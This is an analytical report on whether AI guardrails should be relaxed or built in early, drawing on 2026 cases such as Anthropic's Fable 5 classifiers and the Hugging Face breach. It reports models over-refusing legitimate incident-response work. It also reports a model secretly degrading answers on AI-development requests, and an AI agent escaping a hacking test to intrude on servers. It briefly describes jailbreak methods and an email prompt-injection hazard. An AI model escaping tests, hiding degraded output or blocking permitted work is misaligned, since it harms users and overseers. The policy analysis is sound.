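# Should AI safety guardrails be relaxed to preserve capability, or should safety be built in from the start?

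## What guardrails are and what they can cost

A guardrail is any measure that stops an AI model from giving certain kinds of help. Developers train some guardrails into the model itself, so that it refuses requests for bomb-making instructions, for example. They place others around the model, usually classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and can block them. This report concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, program, translate or explain chemistry. Developers don't program these abilities in one at a time, so they can't simply leave out the dangerous ones.

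Even with such a list, striking things out would be awkward, because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used to help or to harm. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026), a news article about one company's biology guardrails, gives two examples from medicine. A laboratory has to grow a germ to develop a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from snake venom toxins. Similarly, someone who finds a software flaw can either repair it or use it to break in. Developers mostly worry about uplift, the harmful ability that a person gains from a model and could not have got elsewhere. Researchers estimate uplift by comparing how well one group does a task with the model and another does it with, say, only an internet connection.

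Guardrails can fail in two ways. Over-blocking is refusing or diverting a legitimate request (a false positive), and under-blocking is answering a request that the model should have refused (a false negative). *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, a 2026 audit of many language models, covers both errors. They should be considered together because a model that refused everything would never under-block but would be useless.

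People cause some under-blocking deliberately by using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its guardrails should block. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes jailbreaks that write the request in Morse code, ask in Swahili, or split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. One project gathered over 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers. Many current models resist most of the known tricks, but people keep finding new ones. Partly for this reason, a developer may deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, called a safety margin, in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

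### The life of a model

Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages, beginning with collecting data. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) gives a longer list that follows industry process standards and starts earlier, with defining the problem and the requirements. The earlier start matters because choosing what to build is also a safety decision.

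The tool for that decision is hazard assessment, the systematic search for hazards, their causes and the measures that would prevent them. A hazard is a state of a system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. For example, an AI office assistant that reads incoming email and can send money without anyone checking is a hazard from the moment somebody decides to give it both powers, even if nothing goes wrong on most days. The loss occurs when a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to pay an invoice and the assistant obeys. A developer who spots this hazard at the planning stage can require a human signature without having to rebuild a finished product.

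The next measure is data filtering, which removes chosen material, such as detailed virology papers, from the training data so that the model never learns it. Filtering works, but it is difficult because the collections are vast and multilingual, filters make mistakes, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on context. According to Bengio and colleagues, it seems to be better at removing broad fields of knowledge than narrow behaviours.

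Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from this mass of text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer can intervene during the run, for instance by changing the mix of text partway through. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines when to intervene, using a fairly small model and a broad notion of safety that includes toxic language and general harms. Its authors expect that specific dangers such as bioweapons and hacking would need further work.

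Post-training, the later stage of training, shapes how the model behaves and produces most of its refusals. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the highly rated ones. Developers also attack their own model and train it to withstand the attacks, or try to make it "unlearn" a dangerous subject. Teaching refusal takes little data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, mixed 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a polite refusal, into 20,000 ordinary examples. After training on the mixture, two of their three models refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the third, the smallest, refused more than 75%.

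Developers usually alternate between post-training and internal testing until the results satisfy them. During testing, they measure dangerous abilities, run uplift studies, and hire red teams to try to make the model misbehave. Some developers then write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use. Performance before release is an unreliable guide to what happens afterward. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

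At release, the developer builds the model into a product and can add classifiers. When a request is blocked, some products use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The developer can release the model in steps to larger and larger groups, or set up trusted access, which lifts some guardrails for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. It can also publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Researchers and small firms gain a great deal from that, and can adapt the model to a minority language or keep sensitive data on their own machines. But whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifier or retrain the model until it stops refusing, and nobody can recall the copies.

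When a model stays on the developer's servers, safety work continues while the model is in use. The developer watches for misuse, closes accounts and updates its classifiers. Some attacks only become visible across many requests, so records are important. In June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It has since eased that rule, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* offers eligible business customers an arrangement with no retention.

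### Three costs that share a name

When people say that safety costs capability, they may have any of three complaints in mind. The remedies have little in common.

The first is that the model has become less able. A student brings an algebra problem that last month's version solved; the new version tries, willingly, and gets it wrong. This is the safety tax, the loss of general ability caused by safety training (older papers call it the alignment tax). Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, describe it as a trade: the model holds up better against harmful requests and reasons worse. For an exact definition one can turn to Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. They take a set of harmless reasoning tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, and score the model on it before and after safety training.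 If J₀ is the average score before and J₁ the average score after, then

safety tax = max(0, J₀ − J₁).

The formula measures only losses, so a model that falls from 80 to 76 has a loss of four points, and one that rises from 80 to 81 has a loss of zero.

Under this definition, a refused question earns no marks, just like a wrong answer, so if the test includes prompts that trigger the guardrails, some of the measured "tax" will be refusals. This is much more likely with questions about computer security than with algebra. The tax also may not always exist. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety and evaluation fail together, treats the trade-off as something to measure case by case, because existing studies use the same name for rather different measurements.

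The second complaint is over-blocking, where guardrails keep users from getting help the model could give. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, the ordinary expression for stopping a program, because the request contains the words "kill" and "Python". Their newly cautious models also rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Classifiers outside the model can over-block too. A patient who pastes in blood-test results and asks for an explanation may trigger a biology classifier and get an answer from a weaker model. That is better than a refusal, and for simple questions the patient may lose nothing.

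The third is that the release comes later or costs more. A small company that wants a strong model to check its website for security holes in April has to wait until June because the developer has not finished the guardrails. That was roughly the timetable for the most capable Claude models in 2026. Anthropic gave them to a limited group of security specialists in April and held back a general release until it judged its classifiers strong enough. Filtering data is also expensive, and classifiers need their own computing power for every request they read.

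The compute a safety measure requires depends heavily on the stage of training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, each variant of the pretraining run used 32 high-end chips for six to seven days, while the later fine-tuning used four chips for about four hours. That is around 5,000 chip-hours against 16, a factor of about 300. The ratio will be different at a leading company, since large developers put far more into post-training than this. Still, the gap partly explains why so much safety work happens late, when mistakes take less compute to correct.

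The distinction between over-blocking and damaged reasoning matters most when somebody proposes to remove a guardrail. Removing a classifier immediately ends the over-blocking it caused, along with whatever protection it gave, but doesn't make the model any better at helping a student with algebra. If safety training damaged the model's reasoning, the damage is in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, and only different training can undo it.

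Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the classifiers lifted. In the early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions the two performed effectively alike. Comparing them shows how much the classifiers reduce capability, but not whether safety training made the shared model worse, because both products would have the same loss. A company can also adjust the classifier separately from the model. In August 2026, a rewritten set of rules and a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

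Two kinds of case fit the scheme less neatly. The first is refusals that come from post-training, like the one about Python. These are over-blocking too, but they remain even if every classifier is removed, and only retraining gets rid of them. The second is knowledge that a developer removes on purpose. A model that was not trained on any virology is no worse at algebra, so the removal is not a safety tax in the sense above. For a vaccine researcher, though, the loss is as lasting as a tax would be, because trusted access can switch off a classifier but can't supply knowledge the model never learned.

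### Where the positions part

There are three main positions on what to do about these drawbacks. The first is that developers should relax guardrails now, because the useful work they obstruct outweighs the harm they prevent. The second is that developers should keep guardrails strict while the dangers are serious, and loosen them only as the guardrails become precise enough to avoid obstructing legitimate users. The third is that developers should build safety in from the first stage, so that they rely less on restrictions added at the end.

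People who hold these positions often share the same worries about misuse and the same irritation at pointless refusals. They disagree about five questions, most of them at least partly open to evidence:

- Does safety training cost ability? If it need not, one argument for relaxing it falls away.
- Can guardrails be precise? Strictness is much easier to defend as a temporary state than as a permanent one.
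- Do measures taken early, in the data and in pretraining, hold up better under attack than those added later? They would have to, to justify their price.
- Can developers foresee hazards in a system whose abilities they discover only after training it?
- Can a developer afford restraint when its rivals may show none?

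## The case for relaxing guardrails

Suppose a thief asks a chatbot for help breaking into a company's network, and the chatbot refuses. If the thief can download another model that is nearly as good and doesn't refuse, the refusal has cost the thief an afternoon. The company's own security staff, who use the same chatbot to study break-ins, run into the same refusal and may have nothing else ready. People who want guardrails relaxed think this situation is common. Their argument has four steps:

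1. A restriction prevents harm only if the misuser has no comparable model without that restriction.
2. Open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones, which people can reach only through services the developer controls.
3. The cost of the restriction falls on legitimate users.
4. So the restriction does more harm than good.

This substitution argument depends heavily on what a misuser could use instead. Its supporters found a vivid example in July 2026.

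### The refusals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July, an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks by itself, broke into some of the company's servers. The agent had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, but Hugging Face didn't know that yet. Its security team had a log of the intruder's actions, with more than 17,000 events according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 actions. At a minute per action, one analyst would need around seven working weeks to read them all.

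So the team turned to AI, starting with leading models hosted by commercial providers. They had to submit the evidence itself for analysis, including real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Eleven days later, the company published a second report that named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

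The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. They used it to decode most of the commands the agent had encrypted, work out the order of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. AI analysis let them do in hours what would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, they also didn't have to send stolen passwords to another company.

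It is hard to tell how much harm the refusals did. Cisco's security research group, Talos, writes that the switch delayed the response, but neither Talos nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives a figure. The log includes the intruder's last action, so the team can't have finished analysing it until the attack was over. The refusals therefore probably hindered the investigation more than the defence. That still matters, because a company needs to know which credentials an intruder copied before it can tell which ones to replace.

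The incident is good evidence for premise 3, that restrictions burden legitimate users, but poor evidence that restrictions prevent nothing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the intruder was an agent running on OpenAI's own closed models, at least one of them unreleased, and that OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test. It was not somebody who had met a refusal and switched to a free model. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, and added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

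### Ng, Sacks and the security teams

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) went further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, taking the incident as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Ng compares a model to a hammer. A maker can do only so much to make a hammer safe, and whether it helps or harms depends more on the person using it. Ng would put more effort into responsible use and less into making models "safe". He still thinks models should refuse to give detailed directions for hurting oneself or others, or to help with clearly criminal acts.

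The hammer comparison suits an open-weight model, which its maker hands over and may never see in use. A hosted model is more like a locksmith's service, because the company does the work itself, and most people would expect a locksmith to check that the customer has a right to enter. The hammer comparison also leaves out uplift. A shop that refuses to sell a hammer prevents nothing, because other hammers are about as good, but a new model might give a novice a skill that no other tool provides. Ng would presumably reply that open models have "almost caught up", which is premise 2 again. Ng also accuses part of the AI safety field of stoking fear to win regulation that shuts out competitors. Even if Ng is right about their motives, guardrails could still be worth having.

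David Sacks, an AI investor and formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, sees the matter as one of competition with China. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying, in response to the incident, that there is no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", and that doing so only makes America less competitive. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that a few days earlier he had praised "permissionless innovation" while also favouring "addressing risks in a targeted way". Read literally, his objection covers only limits on tasks that Chinese models already do, which leaves room for limits wherever American models are well ahead.

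Security teams have a more practical complaint. Guardrails designed for ordinary users take up defenders' time and effort, which Cisco Talos calls the "safety penalty". When a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, for example, the analyst has to work it out by hand. Attackers face no such penalty. In Talos's view, hosted models reasoned so much better than open ones a few months ago that the penalty was worth accepting, but open models have since closed most of that gap. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, similarly told Forlini that a team in the middle of an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue's business depends on open models, but that doesn't make him wrong about what his responders needed.

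### How close the open models are

For some tasks that a guardrail blocks, people can use another model instead. In June 2026 the US government blocked distribution of Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws despite its guardrails. Anthropic then tried less capable models on the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that many of them found the flaws too, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Even a perfect guardrail on Fable 5 would not have kept the flaws from someone who had one of the models that found them. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but testing whether other models supply what a guardrail is meant to withhold is a sound method.

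Broader tests are less favourable to the argument. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the closed model Opus 4.6, released that February. On a longer exercise, a simulated attack on a corporate network, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that the leading open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

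The size of the gap depends on the subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes from AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gives these scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and three closed American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
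| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2, the open model, and Mythos Preview are level in mathematics and science, partly because these tests have become too easy to separate them. GLM-5.2 is far behind in the two kinds of programming work. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 on a par with Fable 5, which is hard to believe given how far it trails Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Fable 5.

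An average score can also hide whether a model can do what an attacker needs. ExploitBench gives partial credit for steps such as crashing a program, but an attacker wants arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, clearly better than GLM-5.2. But it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

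So a misuser who wanted complete exploits in July 2026, and whom the best closed models refused, had no comparable substitute. Against easier targets, an open model may be enough. Kimi K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, and anyone who runs a copy of an open model can remove its refusals. Whether an open model can substitute for a closed one therefore depends on how capable it is.

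That ability keeps rising. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of long hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 reached the same threshold that summer. If the lag stays near half a year, a guardrail on a hacking skill will hold it back for about that long. AISI regards the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems. A flaw they fix in March is no use to someone who downloads an equally good model in September, but this only works if the guardrails let defenders use the closed models to fix flaws.

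### Who pays for a refusal

Guardrails often restrict harmless requests, and this is the strongest argument for relaxing them. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security veteran Matt Suiche says that anyone who asks Fable to write secure code is downgraded to a weaker model, because it treats the request as security work rather than ordinary good programming. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered a downgrade, although the model was answering it normally by the time the article appeared.

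A developer can fix a silly false alarm like that one. Security work poses a harder problem because attackers and defenders use the same skills. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an argument that defenders spend every day finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes, and that removing this ability from a model would make it worse at repairing bugs.

Still, guardrails rarely disrupt most people's work. Few of the early Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, so the burden falls heavily on a minority, notably security specialists. The substitution argument also applies to legitimate users, who can download any substitute that a misuser can. Hugging Face couldn't use Opus or Fable for much of its investigation, but it got its analysis from GLM-5.2. If open models were as good as closed ones, refusals would prevent little harm but also cause little. To conclude that guardrails do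 more harm than good, one must also assume that switching is harder for honest people than for dishonest ones.

This argument has some merit, because an attacker chooses tools in advance, while a defender may discover a refusal in the middle of an emergency. GLM-5.2 is also hard to run. It has about 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE, and at one byte each they fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an office computer has. Cisco Talos points out that buying the processors can take months and that most security teams have no specialists to run them. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting models is its business, but a hospital with two IT staff could not.

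The hardware needed to run open models is as much of an obstacle for an unskilled attacker as for a hospital. Commercial services that rent out machines running these models make access easier for both, at a modest price. AISI estimates that one full attempt at a simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with Opus 4.6. Well-funded attackers and defenders already have alternatives, so relaxing guardrails would most affect small defenders and unskilled attackers. Whether to relax them should depend a good deal on which of those two groups has more to gain.

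### Who should set the restrictions

"Guardrails should be relaxed" can mean that nobody should restrict what a model does, or that the user's organisation should set the restrictions instead of the developer. Ng and Sacks both accept some limits, and Cisco Talos explicitly asks for safeguards controlled by the organisation that uses the model, which it calls "operational sovereignty". A bank might let its security team analyse malware and forbid its AI agents to touch customer accounts. The bank knows who is using the model, whereas the guardrails at Hugging Face could not identify the user. The bank's work also wouldn't stop because a provider in California had changed a policy.

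If every organisation could write its own rules, criminal gangs could too, so somebody outside has to decide which organisations may. For a hosted model, that is naturally the developer, through a trusted access programme like the one Hugging Face later joined at OpenAI, but nobody makes that decision for an open-weight model. Talos suggests a middle option, in which the firms in an industry jointly pay for a model without a vendor's restrictions and govern it themselves. It calls the idea speculative, since the members would have to agree on rules and might all need the model at once during a large attack.

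The argument for letting users set the limits is also much stronger for defending one's own computers than for virology, even if the users are equally honest in both cases. A bank that sets careless rules for its own network will suffer much of the damage itself, so it has good reason to take care, whereas a laboratory with careless rules for work on viruses could cause an outbreak whose victims are mostly elsewhere.

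### What evidence would settle it

Even if all three premises are roughly true, step 4 doesn't follow until somebody compares sizes. Let H be the harm that misusers would do with the guarded model if its guardrail came off, and H₀ the harm they can do anyway with the best freely available model. Let s be the share of the difference that the guardrail actually stops, and C the cost to legitimate users, on the same scale. Then the guardrail does more good than harm when

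s × (H − H₀) > C.

Supporters of relaxing guardrails believe that doing so would add almost no harm beyond what open models already make possible. Where they are right, guardrails aren't justified even if they irritate users only slightly. Where a closed model has a dangerous ability that no open model has, guardrails could prevent enough harm to justify a lot of irritation.

The most useful evidence would come from uplift studies that give the comparison group the best open-weight model as well as an internet connection. Internet access alone made sense as a baseline when it was the best alternative, but a determined misuser can now download a capable model. Researchers would give both groups the same task, lift the guardrails on the closed model for the test, and count how many people in each group complete the dangerous step. They would need to include novices as well as experts, and to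 repeat the study whenever a much better open model appears. They would also need to know how much guardrails hinder legitimate work. Talos advises organisations to measure how often models refuse their legitimate requests, which is a start, but the measure would be more useful if it also included the hours lost.

The answer may well differ by field. In computer security the evidence is fairly good, but AISI and CAISI measured what models do by themselves, which is only a rough guide to what people achieve with them. AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive questions than American models do, and in more detail. But the test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show that a novice could use GLM-5.2 in place of a model that gives correct instructions for growing a virus.

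## The case for strict guardrails that are loosened as they improve

Developers have to weigh harm against inconvenience for every request, usually without knowing who is asking. People who favour strict guardrails argue that wrongly restricting a request is a much less serious mistake than wrongly allowing one. A student whose question about cell division goes to a weaker model loses a few minutes, but if a model supplies the missing step in making a weapon, people may die, and improving the classifier later can't undo that.

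### When to block a request

For a single request, let p be the probability that it is harmful, B the loss from blocking it if it is harmless, and H the harm from answering it if it is harmful. H was earlier a total for all misusers, but here it covers one answer. It should still include only harm from uplift.

Blocking is a mistake only if the request was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Answering has an expected cost of p × H. The developer should block when answering costs more, that is, when p × H > (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

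p > B / (B + H).

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be one half, and the developer would block any request that was more likely harmful than not. If H is instead 10,000 times B, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. A request that is 99.9% likely to be innocent still has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, which is about ten times the threshold. Blocking 1,000 such requests would, on average, lose 999 B and prevent harm equal to 10,000 B.

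The safety margin exists because allowing a harmful request does more damage than blocking a harmless one, and it would be needed even if the classifier estimated every probability perfectly. Right at the threshold, there are 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so a user who points out that nearly all blocked requests are harmless hasn't shown that the threshold is wrong.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks, many of which disguise a request as something more innocent. If the classifier's boundary lay exactly where dangerous requests begin, a slight disguise would get one past it. Anthropic argues that with a wide margin, many jailbreaks only get an attacker answers that were probably harmless anyway. The company worries much more about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

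A fallback model makes strict guardrails easier to justify, because B is then only the difference between a good answer and a slightly worse one. If that cuts B to a tenth, the threshold drops to about 0.001%. But the fallback model has to be much less useful to an attacker, or H shrinks as well.

A developer can loosen a guardrail like this in two ways. It can raise the threshold, which means deciding that H is smaller or B larger than it had thought. Or it can keep the threshold and get better at telling requests apart, which is what supporters of this position have in mind. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a crude classifier can tell only that a request is about biology, and a better one can separate everyday questions from laboratory work:

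| Group | Requests | Harmful | Share harmful | Decision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All biology, unsorted | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | Block |
| Health questions and schoolwork | 950,000 | 5 | 0.0005% | Answer |
| Laboratory work | 50,000 | 495 | 0.99% | Block |

With the crude classifier, the developer blocks every request and loses 999,500 B. With the better one, it blocks 95% fewer requests and the total loss falls to about 99,500 B. The developer is no more tolerant of danger than before, but roughly half of the remaining loss comes from answering five harmful requests that the crude classifier would have stopped.

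### Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5 is a good test of this position because the company said at the start that the guardrails were too strict and that it meant to relax them. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). They sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, and told the user. On average this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions, but it was no longer sure that this was enough for a model this capable. In terms of the rule, H had gone up and the threshold had come down, so the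 classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document it published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, explains how the cybersecurity guardrail works. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When Anthropic ran the guarded model on exploit-building tasks, the guardrail flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

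The launch announcement left a fourth restriction out of its list. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 degraded its own responses when someone asked for help building cutting-edge AI, rather than handing the request to Opus. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models carried similar risks without similar safeguards. The restriction was narrow, covering work such as building pretraining systems and designing AI chips, but it was hidden from the person asking. Users protested, and on 11 June Anthropic replaced it with an ordinary fallback that notifies the user.

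Hiding a block from users makes B much larger, although it also makes it harder for attackers to learn how to avoid the block. A researcher who doesn't know that a weaker model answered may build on a bad answer instead of going elsewhere. Users also can't report false positives that they can't see, and a developer that promises to make its guardrails more precise needs those reports.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after it learned of Amazon's method for getting Fable 5 to find software flaws. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on 30 June.

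Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the company's figure that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, which isn't a success rate for attacks in general. The new classifier also flagged more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. Users soon complained that the model had become "dumber". According to the software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside benchmarking firm needed a day to trace the problem to a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, rather than to a change in the model.

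The first big loosening came on 7 August, in biology. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised rules. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Patients could now ask Fable about lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable still couldn't be used for professional drug development.

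Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. It gave no miss rate alongside the 85%, so outsiders can't work out how much of the change came from better sorting and how much from a higher tolerance for risk, though the description of the work suggests it was mostly better sorting.

Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards changed next, on 1 September, with Fable 5.1. MacRumors (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, extra safeguards still keep the model from doing certain tasks in dual-use fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

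Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, continued the trend. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. They still block penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), writing exploits, and most biology research.

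However, each remaining block may now deprive users of more capability than it used to. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Fable has improved considerably since June, and Anthropic now sells Opus 5.5. Blocked users are therefore further behind unblocked ones than at launch, though this also means that blocks hinder attackers more.

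### Why Anthropic didn't wait

Anthropic's main defence of the broad blocking is that the alternative was to delay the whole model. In August it estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". This is plausible, since the improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. Waiting for it would have delayed access by about two months even for people who wanted Fable for unrelated work such as spreadsheets or translation.

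The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, makes the same point from the user's side. He argues that Anthropic was never going to offer an unrestricted Mythos to everyone, so without the guardrails users would have been "getting put back into Opus 100% of the time" instead of about 5%. He found the classifiers imprecise and was annoyed that he couldn't ask Fable about its own system card, but he thought Anthropic was right to worry more about false negatives.

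This argument is strong for people using Anthropic's apps. If the guardrails flagged a biologist's question in June, she still got an answer from Opus 4.8, the model she would have been using anyway, and she could use Fable for everything else. The argument is weaker for software companies that connect their own programs to the model. Unless a company had set up a fallback itself, a flagged request returned a block and a reason instead of an answer from Opus.

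The argument also leaves out a third option, launching on the same day with narrower classifiers. Anthropic rejected that because it thought the possible harm was too great, so its case still depends on its estimate of H. The comparison with a delay also becomes less persuasive the longer a restriction lasts. In June, the realistic alternative to a crude classifier was no Fable at all, but in November the alternative is a better classifier, and users who are still blocked can fairly ask why it isn't ready.

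### Nobody knows how large H is

The factor of 10,000 above was only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If H is 1,000 times B, the threshold rises to about 0.1%, and the developer in the table should answer all one million unsorted biology requests. If H is a million times B, the threshold is 0.0001%, and even the health questions should stay blocked. Reasonable people could disagree by that much. They also have to guess p, since a clever attacker's request looks like everyone else's.

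Anthropic gathers evidence about H. In one exercise, it paired six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, with experts in using AI and gave them 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an engineered fungus. With help from Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. This suggests that the model can replace scarce expertise, though six teams is a very small sample and no team worked without AI. In a separate chemical weapons exercise, seven chemists had the model, and the comparison group was only three chemists, who had the internet alone.

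Anthropic has to decide from results like these whether a model crosses its danger thresholds. It treated Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes such marginal calls as "a function of vibes". He thinks most of them turn out well, and wants Anthropic to say which results would have triggered the higher threshold.

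Supporters of strict guardrails can reply that relaxing one also requires a guess. Anyone who would answer the million unsorted requests must believe that H is less than about 2,000 times B, because otherwise the 500 harmful answers would do more damage than the 999,500 unnecessary blocks. That belief needs as much evidence as the opposite one.

They can add that an estimate that is too high is easier to recover from than one that is too low. Users complain within hours when a classifier is too strict, and the developer can adjust it. If the estimate is too low, the developer may not find out until there is an outbreak. This is a good reason to start strict and loosen later, but complaints reveal only some of the harm from strictness. If a laboratory finds a treatment a year later than it would have with a better model, nobody will know to complain. And since a large enough H justifies blocking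 anything, a developer ought to write down in advance what evidence would lower its estimate.

### When the blocked user is a defender

The calculation above assumes that B is a small annoyance. For a security team trying to close a hole before criminals use it, or for Hugging Face's responders with their blocked logs, B can be much closer to H, the harm that the guardrail is meant to prevent. If B is a tenth of H, the threshold is about 9%, and the developer should answer many requests that look quite suspicious.

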